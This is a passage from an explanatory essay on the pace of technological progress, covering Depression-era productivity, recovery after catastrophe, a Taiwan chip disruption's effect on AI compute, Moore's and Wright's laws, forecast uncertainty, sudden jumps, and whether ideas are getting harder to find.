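*The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy* (Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer, 2017) disputes the ranking. It argues that Kendrick's data missed much of the improvement in workers' education, so the resulting growth was counted as technological progress. The paper's own estimate of technological progress for 1929 to 1941 is lower than its estimates for both post-war periods.

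| Period | Field, private economy | Bakker and colleagues, private economy | Field, manufacturing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1919–29 | 1.97% | – | – |
| 1929–41 | 2.27% | 1.86% | 3.05% |
| 1941–48 | 1.51% | – | −1.40% |
| 1948–60 | – | 1.98% | – |
| 1960–73 | – | 2.21% | – |

*Growth in total factor productivity per year.*

The 1930s may not have been the century's best period for technological progress, but technology clearly kept advancing through the worst depression in American history. That doesn't mean the Depression helped. Most of the switch to electric motors, for example, had happened in the 1920s.

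Babina, Bernstein and Mezzanotti (2022), in *Financial Disruptions and the Organization of Innovation*, tried to isolate the Depression's effect by comparing counties where many banks failed with counties where few did. Patents by independent inventors, who had produced about 70% of American patents in the 1920s, fell by 13% more in the harder-hit counties, and the gap lasted for 70 years. But the lost patents were mostly of lower quality, and large firms in the same counties patented more, partly because young inventors who could no longer raise money went to work for them. These results show that a financial crisis can change who invents for decades, though a comparison between counties can't show whether the country as a whole invented more or less.

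### Would technology recover from a global collapse?

Most of the world's people, books and factories have survived every disaster so far, so nobody has data on one that destroyed most of them.

The researcher Luisa Rodriguez tried to estimate how long recovery would take, drawing on conversations with Haydn Belfield, who studies catastrophic risks, and Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a guide to rebuilding technology from scratch. She took a very pessimistic case in which the survivors lose both industry and farming. Her reasoning runs as follows:

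1. Our species took 200,000 to 300,000 years to reach an industrial society the first time, so 250,000 years is a rough upper limit.
2. Survivors would have tools, books, scrap metal and memories that early humans lacked, which might make recovery 3 to 90 times faster than the first time.
3. Her optimistic range is therefore 100 to 3,700 years, and her pessimistic range is 1,000 to 33,000 years.
4. If the yearly risk of natural extinction is about 1 in 870,000, humanity has a 97% to 99.99% chance of surviving long enough to recover.

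The last step is less reassuring than it looks because it counts only the chance that natural causes wipe people out before they rebuild. Survivors might instead remain farmers or hunters indefinitely. People invented agriculture independently in several places, so they would probably do so again, but the Industrial Revolution happened only once. Rodriguez later thought permanent stagnation more likely than she had at first, mainly because extreme global warming could make farming difficult for a very long time.

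Her timescales could also be much too long. Survivors would already know that aeroplanes and antibiotics are possible, which early inventors had to discover, and they would have examples to take apart. By one rough argument, it might take a century to reach the level of ancient Athens and another to rebuild industry. On this view, poor countries that caught up with rich ones by copying their technology are a better guide than the Stone Age. But those countries could buy machines and hire teachers from abroad. Survivors would have to rely on books, which leave out much of what skilled workers know, and a violent struggle for food might kill many of the people best able to use them.

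Fuel is a more serious worry. The first industrial societies burned coal that lay close to the surface, and we have used up much of the coal and oil that was easiest to reach, along with much of the most accessible phosphate rock, which farmers need for fertiliser. More expensive energy might only slow recovery, but it could stop it if output never grew faster than population and every gain went into feeding more people. The philosopher William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), is optimistic that civilisation would recover even from an extremely deadly catastrophe, but he sees the loss of easily accessible coal as a real threat to recovery and a reason to leave some in the ground. Charcoal could replace coal in making iron, as it still does on an industrial scale in Brazil. Rivers could generate electricity, and ruined cities would contain a lot of refined metal. Nobody knows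 whether these substitutes would be enough for a whole society to industrialise.

The answer also depends on the technology. If 99% of people died, about 80 million would remain, sixteen times as many as were alive 10,000 years ago by Bostrom's figures. That is plenty of people to farm, make steel and build simple electrical equipment, but it may be too few to make advanced computer chips, which rely on thousands of specialised suppliers around the world. Survivors might keep old computers running for years but be unable to make new ones.

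### If Taiwan stopped making chips

A much smaller disaster could set AI back severely, because so much of its hardware comes from one island. In 2022, Taiwan had 69% of the world's capacity for making the most advanced logic chips (those below 10 nanometres) and South Korea had the rest, according to a 2024 report by the Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group. The Taiwanese company TSMC took about 70% of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in mid-2025, according to the research firm TrendForce. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon depend on TSMC for their main AI chips.

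TSMC started volume production in Arizona in late 2024 and plans eventually to have about 30% of its capacity for its most advanced chips there. But the first Nvidia Blackwell chips made in Arizona, in 2025, still had to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging, which joins the processor to its memory. An American factory cannot fully replace a Taiwanese one until packaging moves too.

A war, a blockade or a major earthquake could interrupt chip production in Taiwan. A blockade could do so without damaging any factories, because Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel.

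The supply of most new AI chips would stop almost immediately, apart from those already packaged and shipped. Companies would have to halt or shrink new data centres, and training runs that needed more chips than a company already had would have to wait. Samsung and Intel could make some advanced chips, but designs for TSMC's process need months of rework before another company's factory can use them, and neither has enough spare capacity to fill the gap.

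Existing data centres outside Taiwan would keep running. People could still use today's models, and laboratories could still train new ones and look for better algorithms on the chips they had. Those chips would wear out slowly. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia chips, faults in the chips or their memory caused 220 interruptions in 54 days. At that rate, about 9% of the chips would develop a fault each year, and technicians could return some to service.

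Suppose that each year, the total computing power of the world's AI chips normally doubles and better algorithms triple what each unit of computing power can do. Effective compute, the product of the two, would grow 36-fold over two years, or ninefold if no new chips arrived. AI would keep improving, but after those two years it would have a quarter of the effective compute it would otherwise have had. Even ninefold is probably too high, because researchers need chips to test new algorithms.

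The American rubber shortage of 1942 is a useful precedent for the loss of Taiwan's chip factories. Japan's conquests in Southeast Asia cut the United States off from 97% of its rubber supply. According to *The U.S. Rubber Famine during World War II*, the shortage reduced productivity and harmed the country's military capability, even though many people had foreseen the risk. The government paid for new synthetic rubber plants, and the country got through the war. Replacing Taiwan's factories would probably take longer. TSMC's first Arizona factory took more than three years to go from the start of construction to volume production, even with help from experienced Taiwanese engineers.

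Those engineers may matter more than the buildings. Dutch, Japanese and American companies make most of the machines in a chip factory and could make more, though only slowly. The people who know how to run thousands of process steps with very few defects are much harder to replace. If they survived and could work elsewhere, the most likely result would be a delay of several years. Without them, even companies with the money and the machines might take much longer to make chips as good as those made before the disaster.

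## How steadily do single technologies improve?

The estimate of what AI would lose without Taiwan's factories assumed that computing power doubles and algorithmic efficiency triples every year. Real technologies improve less evenly. Their average rates can hold for decades, but they vary so much over a few years that forecasters can easily mistake random variation for a change of pace.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

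Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chipmaker Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double about every two years. Researchers now use "Moore's law" for any technology whose cost falls exponentially with time:

cost after *t* years = starting cost × e^(*μt*),

where *μ* is the proportional change per year. It is about −0.10 for a technology that gets 10% cheaper every year.

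The engineer Theodore Wright proposed a different law in 1936, after studying aircraft factories. In Wright's law, cost depends on *x*, the total number of units that anyone has ever made:

cost of a unit = cost of the first unit × *x*^(−*w*).

Each doubling of *x* cuts the cost by the same percentage, called the learning rate, which equals 1 − 2^(−*w*). If *w* is 0.32, the learning rate is 20%. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that Wright looked only at workers getting better at building a fixed design. Later researchers applied the law to whole technologies whose designs keep changing.

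If Wright's law is the true one, a government can bring down the price of solar panels faster by buying them, whereas under Moore's law it can only wait.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested six such laws on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013). They fitted each law to the data up to some past date and compared its forecasts with what happened next, a method called hindcasting. Wright's law did best, with Moore's close behind. A law based on economies of scale, in which only the current year's production matters, did worse over short periods. The most flexible laws fitted the past well but forecast badly.

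Wright's and Moore's laws performed almost equally well because production usually grows exponentially too. Suppose cost falls by 10% a year while cumulative production grows by 30% a year, both compounded continuously. Then cost is proportional to e^(−0.1*t*) and *x* to e^(0.3*t*), so cost is also proportional to *x*^(−1/3). Both laws fit such data perfectly, so no amount of it could show which is right. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) found the same near-tie in 51 products. They also warn that falling costs may cause production to grow, rather than the reverse, because people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper.

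American weapons production in the Second World War avoids this problem because the government ordered weapons almost regardless of price. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022) attributed roughly half of the fall in the weapons' costs to experience and half to the passage of time.

The two laws will eventually give different forecasts for solar power. At current growth rates, solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036, so their growth must slow before then. In *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026) forecast that solar electricity will cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050 under Moore's law and $12 to $15 under Wright's. They consider this gap small compared with the uncertainty of such forecasts.

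### How much the rate varies by chance

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, added noise to Moore's law. They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

log cost this year = log cost last year + *μ* + noise.

The noise has an average of zero and a standard deviation of *K*. In a random walk, a bad year has a lasting effect because cost continues from its new level instead of returning to the old trend line.

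Suppose a forecaster estimates *μ* from the last *m* yearly changes and predicts the log of cost *τ* years ahead. The variance of the error is

*K*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*).

The first term comes from future noise, because each year adds a shock with variance *K*² and the shocks accumulate. The second comes from not knowing the true rate. An average of *m* noisy changes has variance *K*²/*m*, and projecting it *τ* years ahead multiplies the error by *τ* and so the variance by *τ*². The second term is larger when the forecast covers more years than the data.

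If a technology truly improves by 10% a year, with yearly noise of 10 percentage points, an average over five years has a standard error of 10/√5, or about 4.5 points. Measured improvement could easily be 14% a year in one five-year period and 6% in the next, even though the underlying rate hadn't changed. One of two neighbouring five-year averages will be more than double the other nearly a third of the time.

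This makes forecasts less reliable. The central forecast for this technology's cost in ten years is 37% of today's. With only five years of data, the one-standard-deviation range is 21% to 64%. With 30 years of data, it narrows to between 26% and 53%. More data would not narrow it much further, because the remaining uncertainty is about the future.

Farmer and Lafond checked their formula with 6,391 hindcasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the length of the forecast as predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as independent yearly shocks would produce. Part of one year's shock seems to carry over into the next. The standard error in the example rises from 4.5 points to 5.9 with the carry-over that best fits their results, so chance can produce even bigger differences between periods.

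The forecasts also improved as they used more years of history, up to the 16 years that could be tested well. If the underlying rates had kept changing, old data would have been misleading. This is good evidence that the typical technology in the collection had a fairly steady underlying rate, despite a lot of noise.

Their forecast for solar panels has held up so far. In 2013 panels cost 82 cents per watt of capacity, and past data gave a *μ* of −0.10 and a *K* of 0.15. That implies a central forecast of about 30 cents for 2023. Baumgärtner and Farmer put the actual figure at about 26 cents, though in 2020 dollars rather than 2013 dollars.

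### Sudden jumps

Some changes are too large to be noise. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) collected sudden jumps in technology to help judge whether AI might make one. The researchers looked for inventions that seemed likely to have caused a jump, chose measures that might show it, and expressed its size in years of progress at the old rate. If a record had been rising by 2 units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, that was 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years.

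Grace (2020) examined 38 trends and found 88 jumps, each equal to at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate, which came from 63 events. Many of the trends were too irregular to extrapolate. Only ten events clearly broke an established trend by more than a century of earlier progress, and another five clearly did so by between ten and a hundred years.

Several things produced the biggest jumps:

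- **A new physical effect.** Explosives had become about four times as powerful, weight for weight, over roughly a thousand years. The first nuclear weapons were thousands of times as powerful as TNT.
- **A threshold.** Aeroplanes were faster than ships for years before any could fly far enough to cross the Atlantic. When one finally crossed without stopping in 1919, all those years of improvement reached the transatlantic speed record at once.
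- **Someone willing to pay for an extreme.** The steamship *Great Eastern* of 1858 weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It lost money for years.

The *Great Eastern* also shows how much the measured size of a jump depends on the assumed trend. The ship was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. But the sizes of large warships had been growing faster than exponentially, and it was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that trend.

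Of the 88 jumps, 73 were in trends that track a single feature of a product, such as height or size. Trends that track how well a product does its main job had only two, both smaller than a century's worth of progress. Builders can set a height record by sacrificing other things, such as low cost, but they can't improve a product's overall usefulness that way. Chess programs made no jump worth ten years of progress between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that helped start the modern AI boom, didn't make one either, though AI Impacts had only two years of earlier results to compare it with.

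About half of the trends had a jump of some kind. That is a loose upper limit for technology in general, because the researchers went looking for jumps.

A jump changes the level a technology has reached, but need not change how fast it improves afterwards. After the *Great Eastern*, a jump in ship size, nobody built a larger ship for about forty years. By contrast, the discovery of a new family of superconductors in the 1980s changed the rate of improvement. The highest temperature at which any known material superconducts had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, then rose by 5.7 degrees a year.

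Smaller advances are common. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) used 1.74 million catalogue records of electronic components to track the best available products on 29 measures, such as the speed of memory chips. They counted any rise of more than about 26% between observations as a substantial advance, and 78% of these bursts lasted a single year. In three-year periods that began with an advance, the first year supplied 79% of the gain on average. The 79% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because choosing periods that begin with a big advance guarantees that the first year's share will be large. They also found that information about competitors and the range of products on sale didn't help to predict the next advance.

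### Why chips stopped getting faster clocks

A processor's clock frequency is the number of steps it performs per second. According to *Technologies and Computing Paradigms* (2022), the clock frequency of Intel's processors increased 200-fold between 1986 and 2003. That is about 37% a year. In 2002, people predicted 30-gigahertz processors by 2010, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *A decade at the ceiling*. This prediction roughly continued the trend, but the practical limit turned out to be around 4 gigahertz.

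The growth had depended on Dennard scaling, a rule that the engineer Robert Dennard and colleagues set out in 1974. Smaller transistors switch faster and can run at a lower voltage. The power a chip uses is proportional to its frequency and to the square of its voltage. So if voltage falls in step with transistor size, a chip can hold more transistors and run them faster without getting hotter. But below a certain voltage, transistors leak too much current when they are supposed to be off.

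Processors' power use had also grown because designers raised frequencies faster than Dennard's rule allowed and voltages fell more slowly than it required (Horowitz, 2014). The best processors used 5 to 10 watts in 1990 and 100 to 150 watts in 2004, according to the National Academies' *Computer and Semiconductor Technology Trends and Implications*. Cooling systems couldn't remove any more heat. Intel cancelled two planned processors in 2004, and chipmakers began to put several slower processors, or cores, on each chip.

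Progress in chips slowed around 2005 by some measures but not by others. Clock frequency almost stopped rising. *Trends in Processor Architecture* (2018) reports that performance on standard tests grew by 52% a year from 1986 to 2003 and by about 22% a year after that. The number of transistors per chip kept doubling about every two years, although chipmakers needed ever more researchers to keep that up. Chipmakers also added cores, but these helped only with work that programmers could divide into parts and run at the same time, so many older programs stopped getting faster with each new chip.

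Engineers could recognise this break quickly because they understood its physical cause. Detecting a break from statistics alone can be very slow. If improvement in the earlier example slowed from 10% a year to 5%, the change would take about 16 years of new data to reach two standard errors, the usual minimum for taking a difference seriously.

### Algorithms improve in leaps

Computing gets faster through better algorithms as well as better hardware. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) traced the history of 113 families of algorithms through 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. The algorithms in each family give exact solutions to the same problem, such as sorting a list or finding the shortest route between two points.

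They measured how the number of steps grows with *n*, the size of the problem. An algorithm that needs about *n*² steps is much slower on large problems than one that needs about *n* log *n*. Switching from the first to the second makes the work about 100 times faster when *n* is a thousand, and about 50,000 times faster when *n* is a million. A single discovery can therefore help users with large problems far more than users with small ones.

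| Size of problem | Improvement per year, median family | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

Improvement rates vary widely around the median. Nearly half of the families hardly improved, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average. These yearly averages are misleading, because a family had only 1.44 improvements on average after its first algorithm. If one discovery makes an algorithm a million times faster and nothing else improves it over 50 years, the average is 32% a year, even though all the improvement came in a single year. For the problem of arranging a search tree in the best way, the two major advances both came in 1971, and nobody had found a faster exact method by 2021.

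Progress on these problems also slowed. Researchers improved 34% of the families known by then in the 1970s, and a smaller share in later decades. Some algorithms had reached the mathematical limit, so nobody could improve them. Researchers may also have found the easiest ideas first or turned to approximate methods, which Sherry and Thompson left out. We therefore can't infer much from their count about the algorithms behind modern AI, nearly all of which are approximate.

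Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020) expected computing in general to become more like this. They predicted "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic" gains from better software, algorithms and chip designs, which must provide more of the improvement as chipmakers run out of ways to shrink transistors.

### How a chain of S-curves can look smooth

Transistor counts rose steadily for half a century, which is puzzling if single advances come in bursts and then run out. *The real cost of sequencing* gives the usual explanation, that such a trend is the sum of many S-curves. As one technique levels off, the next is improving rapidly. For example, when simply shrinking transistors stopped working well, chipmakers turned to copper wiring, then new insulating materials, and then transistors that stand up from the chip's surface like fins.

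Suppose each technique eventually multiplies performance by ten, following a logistic S-curve on a logarithmic scale, and a new technique reaches its midpoint every five years. Performance then grows by 58% a year on average. If a technique takes about nine years to go from 10% to 90% of its total gain, the curves overlap so much that the growth rate, measured on the logarithmic scale, varies by only about 1%. If that takes about four and a half years, the rate swings by 30% in either direction, and the trend starts to look like a staircase.

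The smooth version gives almost no warning that it is about to end. Suppose that one technique turns out to be the last:

| Time | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 5 years before the last technique's midpoint | 58% |
| At its midpoint | 46% |
| 5 years after | 9% |
| 10 years after | 1% |

At the first of these dates, research on a successor should already be well under way, but performance data would show no sign of the slowdown. Anyone trying to foresee it would have to look at laboratory research.

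A chain can fail because no successor is ready, or because every candidate meets the same physical limit, as when heat limited clock speeds. It can also fail because one part of a product doesn't improve. Baumgärtner and Farmer found that wind turbines got about 4% cheaper a year, while the other costs of building a wind farm, such as installation and permits, didn't fall at all. Those costs set a floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour on the cost of wind power, however cheap turbines become. The cost of solar panels and the other costs of a solar plant both fell by about 12% a year, so no similar floor is apparent for solar power.

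Kurzweil's argument for steady acceleration assumes that a new S-curve always begins before the last one flattens. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) traces his argument back to Moore's law. Transistor counts on chips fit this assumption for several decades, but clock speeds did not.

### The technologies missing from the data

Most technologies with long records are ones that succeeded. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten unbroken years of data on both cost and production, so they would have excluded a product that failed after three years. Production rarely fell much in their data, which suggests that they included few declining technologies.

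Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including crude oil, sugar and nuclear electricity. That was reasonable for a study of how technologies improve, but they based the choice on each technology's whole history, which a forecaster at the start would not have had. Their results therefore show how steadily technologies improve among those that do improve, and probably make progress look more dependable than it is for a new technology.

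The first commercial nuclear plant opened in 1956, and solar cells were first put to practical use on a satellite in 1958. By 2013, a watt of solar capacity cost about 2,330 times less than in 1956, while nuclear electricity had become two or three times more expensive. According to *The structure of technological learning* (2026), reactor costs have risen as the world built more reactors, contrary to Wright's law. A forecaster in 1960 had too little data on either technology to tell which one would follow Wright's law.

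## Why does progress across a whole economy speed up and slow down?

Progress across a whole economy is steadier than progress in individual technologies, because an economy uses thousands of them at once and a good decade for solar panels can offset a bad one for nuclear reactors. American income per person has grown about 2% a year for the past 150 years (Jones 2021, *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*). But growth was far slower before that almost everywhere, and the last eighty years include two slowdowns and a revival.

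### The record

For almost all of the 200,000 years that modern humans have existed, technology advanced extremely slowly, according to *Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture*. Income per person hardly grew. Its growth rate rose from about 0.5% a year to 2% during the nineteenth century, as Kremer (1993) notes in *Population Growth and Technological Change*.

Economists have much better data for recent decades. The table shows rounded Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for output per hour in American businesses outside farming. Output per hour rises when technology improves, but it also rises when workers get more machinery, so it tracks technology less closely than total factor productivity does.

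| Period | Growth in output per hour, per year |
|---|---|
| 1947–73 | 2.8% |
| 1973–95 | 1.5% |
| 1995–2004 | 3% |
| 2004–19 | 1.4% |
| 2019 to mid-2025 | 1.8% |

Output per hour doubles in 25 years at the 1947–73 rate and in 50 years at the 2004–19 rate. Western Europe and Japan grew even faster than the United States after the war, largely by adopting technology that American firms already used. Their growth also slowed in the 1970s. The revival that began in 1995 was mostly American. Britain has done especially badly since the 2008 financial crisis, with growth in output per hour falling from about 2% a year to about 0.5%.

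### The idea equation

Economists who study long-run growth usually start from the fact that any number of people can use the same idea at once. In Jones's example, a million workers need a million computers, but someone has to write the spreadsheet program only once. So everyone's income depends on the total stock of ideas, and more people looking for ideas can make everyone richer.

The simplest assumption is that each researcher adds a fixed amount to the level of technology, *A*, every year, so that d*A*/d*t* = *S*, where *S* is research effort. This needs two corrections. The first is that researchers sometimes duplicate each other's work, so twice as many of them may produce less than twice as much. Replacing *S* with *S*^*λ* allows for this. If *λ* is 0.5, it takes four times as many researchers to double the rate of progress.

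Existing knowledge also affects how easy it is to discover more. It gives researchers better tools, but it also means that somebody has already made the easy discoveries. Multiplying by *A*^(1−*β*) covers both possibilities:

d*A*/d*t* = *S*^*λ* × *A*^(1−*β*).

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the proportional growth rate, *g*:

*g* = *S*^*λ* / *A*^*β*.

The number *β* measures how quickly proportional improvements get harder as technology advances. If *β* is 0, a fixed number of researchers can keep technology growing by the same percentage every year. If *β* is 1, they add the same absolute amount each year, so the percentage growth rate falls. If *β* is above 1, the absolute amount also shrinks.

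Now suppose research effort grows at a rate *n*. The top of the fraction then grows at *λn* and the bottom at *βg*. The growth rate stays constant only if these are equal, so steady growth requires

*g* = *λn*/*β*.

With *λ* = 1, *β* = 3 and research effort growing by 4.5% a year, technology improves by 1.5% a year. If research effort stops growing, technology still improves, but by a smaller percentage each year.

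The equation also implies that, outside this steady state, the growth rate changes at a proportional rate of *λn* − *βg*. Progress speeds up if research effort grows fast enough to outweigh the rising difficulty, and slows down if it doesn't. The essay *Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"* likewise argues that neither the difficulty of ideas nor the effort to find them can explain growth alone.

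A single increase in research, even a permanent one, raises the growth rate only temporarily if *β* is above zero. Suppose a country permanently doubles its research effort, with *λ* = 1 and *β* = 3. Growth doubles at once, but the faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so growth drifts back to its old rate. The level of technology ends up 26% higher than it would have been. The return to the old rate can take a long time. Jones considers an economy whose technology is growing by 2% a year and whose steady rate is 1%. Growth gets halfway back to the steady rate in 14 years if *β* is 3, but takes 203 years if *β* is 0.2.

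### More people, more ideas

Kremer used a version of this equation to explain why growth sped up over most of human history. He assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something, so research effort is proportional to population. The rest of the argument is a loop:

1. A larger population makes more inventions.
2. Better technology lets the same land feed more people.
3. The population grows until income per person is back where it started.
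4. The larger population then invents even faster.

Let *p* be population and let output be *A* × *p*^*α*, where *α* is below 1 because land is fixed and extra workers add less and less. Income per person is then *A* / *p*^(1−*α*). If population always adjusts to keep income per person constant, population grows 1/(1−*α*) times as fast as technology. In Kremer's simplest version, *β* is 0 and *λ* is 1, so technology's growth rate is proportional to *p*, and therefore population's growth rate is too.

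This is faster than exponential growth, because each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Kremer's data imply about half a percentage point of annual growth for every billion people alive. At that rate, the population would take about 95 years to grow from one billion to two billion, and 48 years from two billion to four billion. The actual doublings took roughly 100 years and 45 years.

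The same formula gives an infinite population on a particular date. In 1960 the engineers von Foerster, Mora and Amiot calculated that date, presumably as a joke, as Friday 13 November 2026. The actual population in 2026 is about 8.3 billion. Kremer's fuller model avoids this problem by limiting how fast people can have children. Once technology improves faster than the population grows, income per person rises, and richer families choose to have fewer children. World population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s and has been falling since.

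Kremer's most interesting evidence comes from the end of the last ice age, when rising seas separated several populations. If more people make more inventions, the larger regions should have developed more advanced technology, and by 1500 they had. The Old World had the most advanced technology and 4.9 people per square kilometre, followed by the Americas with 0.36 and Australia with 0.026. Tasmania came next in technology, ahead of tiny Flinders Island, where the last inhabitants had died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. The chance of five regions falling into this order at random is 1 in 120.

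That calculation assumes the regions differed only in land area, but they also had different crops, animals and climates. Tasmania may have been more densely populated than Australia, which is mostly desert. Kremer's model also underestimated the population density of the Americas, predicting about a sixth of the true figure when he set it to match the Old World.

The population figures are another weakness. Before 1500 they come mainly from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who relied on archaeology and guesswork for the earliest dates. Other well-known series offer little independent support. DeLong (1998) built his estimates of world output on Kremer's population figures, and Angus Maddison drew heavily on the atlas for the years before 1500, according to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023). Kremer argues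 that random errors would hide the pattern rather than create it, and he found a similar pattern in three other data sets. But Ben Garfinkel argued in 2020 that the data fit a few separate jumps, such as farming and industry, about as well as one smooth acceleration.

Kremer's theory also explains little about when and where growth took off. China had far more people than Britain in 1750, yet steam-powered factories appeared in Lancashire. Kremer accepts that political and economic institutions may matter more than population over short periods or between countries. His argument is still persuasive about the direction of change over ten thousand years.

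### Are ideas getting harder to find?

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues used the idea equation to study more recent growth. They defined research productivity as a field's growth rate divided by its research effort. To measure effort, they divided research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired.

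| Field | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity | *β* |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy, 1930s to 2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold | 3.4 |
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold | 0.2 |
| Corn, 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold | 7.2 |
| Soybeans, 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 19-fold | 6.3 |
| Wheat, 1969–2009 | 6-fold | 12-fold | 6.8 |
| Cotton, 1969–2009 | 11-fold | 4-fold | 2.5 |

The crop figures count only research on better seeds. Including research on pests and weeds makes the declines smaller, and for cotton it turns the decline into a rise. For the economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity halves every 13 years, so the United States must double its research effort that often to keep growing at the same rate.

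Chips are the best case in the table, even though their research productivity fell quickly. It fell quickly because chips improved quickly. With *λ* = 1, the effort needed for a given growth rate is proportional to *A*^*β*. Each doubling of the number of transistors on a chip therefore raised the effort needed for the next by about 15%. If total factor productivity in the American economy doubled, the effort needed to keep it growing at the same rate would rise more than tenfold.

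This also makes it hard to explain all of history with one set of numbers. Kremer's loop produces acceleration only if *β* is low enough. If *α* is two-thirds and *λ* is 1, the limit on *β* is 3, while the modern American estimate is 3.4. Kremer's preferred values were about 0.6 for *β* and 1.2 for *λ*. The loop can still produce acceleration with a higher *β* if land matters less to production than he assumed, but ideas may also have been easier to find in the past.

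If ideas are getting so much harder to find, it may seem odd that American growth has been steady for so long. Jones's answer is that several things happened to be rising at once. He divides the 2% annual growth in income per person since the 1950s roughly as follows:

- 0.7 points from a growing share of people working in research;
- 0.5 points from more schooling;
- 0.3 points from a growing population, which provides more researchers;
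- 0.3 points from putting people and resources to better use, partly because employers discriminated less against women and Black Americans;
- 0.2 points from a larger share of people having jobs.

Of these, only population growth can continue indefinitely. Schooling has already levelled off, with about 85% of young Americans finishing high school and a third finishing a four-year degree. If the other sources ran out too, growth would fall to about 0.3% a year on these figures, and lower still if the population stopped growing. Jones calls this a "back of the envelope" calculation, and he assumed the link between researchers and growth rather than measuring it. But the exact split doesn't affect the main point, which is that most modern growth came from changes that can't go on forever.

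The supply of researchers could still keep growing for some time. Jones points to the many talented people in China and India who never had the chance to do research. The Center for Global Development's *Is The Rate of Global Progress at a Peak?* adds that American children from the richest 1% of families are ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families with below-average incomes, and that fewer than a fifth of American patents list a woman as an inventor. Machines could also take over some of the research, which Jones thinks might speed up growth.

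The theory can explain a gradual slowdown, but not the sharp break in 1973 or the revival in 1995, because research effort rose fairly smoothly. Many economists blamed the break on oil, whose price quadrupled that winter, but American productivity growth didn't recover until nine years after oil became cheap again in 1986.

### Objections to the "harder ideas" account

Clancy argues in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* that researchers' other goals can't fully explain the fall in research productivity. Plant breeders, for example, now also work on resistance to drought and pests, which may not raise yields in a normal year. But if corn research were as productive as ever, the share of it that went into raising yields would have had to fall by 83% to 95%. Clancy also reports that other economists found similar declines in research productivity among German companies and steeper ones among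 Chinese companies, although Japanese industries showed no clear fall.

It may also be wrong to expect growth at a steady percentage rate. If a chef invents one recipe a year, the cookbook grows by 10% in a year when it has ten recipes and by 1% when it has a hundred. According to work by the economist Thomas Philippon, cited by the Center for Global Development, total factor productivity in 23 rich countries over 129 years usually grew by similar amounts rather than similar percentages. Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title for their paper would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. But the number of researchers has increased enormously, and an estimate of *β* above 1 means that each unit of research effort now adds less even in absolute terms.

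*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) poses a more serious challenge. The study followed the patents of all American firms for 45 years and found that firms now get more patents from a given amount of research, but grow less for a given increase in patents. According to Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an earlier version of the study found that the average firm's ratio of patents to research spending had risen 50% since 1977, though the data were too variable to be sure of the increase. It also found that the number of breakthrough patents per dollar, meaning patents whose wording differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones, had tripled.

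Asterisk attributes the slowdown to markets. An economy becomes more productive partly because its best firms take customers from the others, and in the United States this happens less than it used to.

However, the amount of invention in a patent varies. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey says in Chicago Booth's *Why Human Progress Is Not Inevitable* that a product used to have one patent and may now have a thousand. If companies split the same invention into more patents, patents per dollar will rise even if ideas are no easier to find. The stock market also values the average patent less than it used to, which could mean that markets reward inventions less or that each patent contains less invention.

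Weak competition can't explain the chip results, because the number of transistors on the best chip measures the frontier and doesn't depend on whether good companies gain customers. Ideas seem to have become harder to find in many fields, but Fort and colleagues give good reason to doubt that this explains the whole productivity slowdown.

### Why large inventions pay off late

Economists call technologies like steam power, electricity and computers general-purpose technologies, because most industries use them and they prompt further inventions. They often take decades to raise productivity. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Paul David answered him in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) by looking at the history of electricity.

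Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882. In 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took roughly another twenty years to reach half. A factory at that time had one big steam engine, which turned long shafts under the ceiling, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. The first owners to electrify usually replaced the engine with a big electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel but changed little else.

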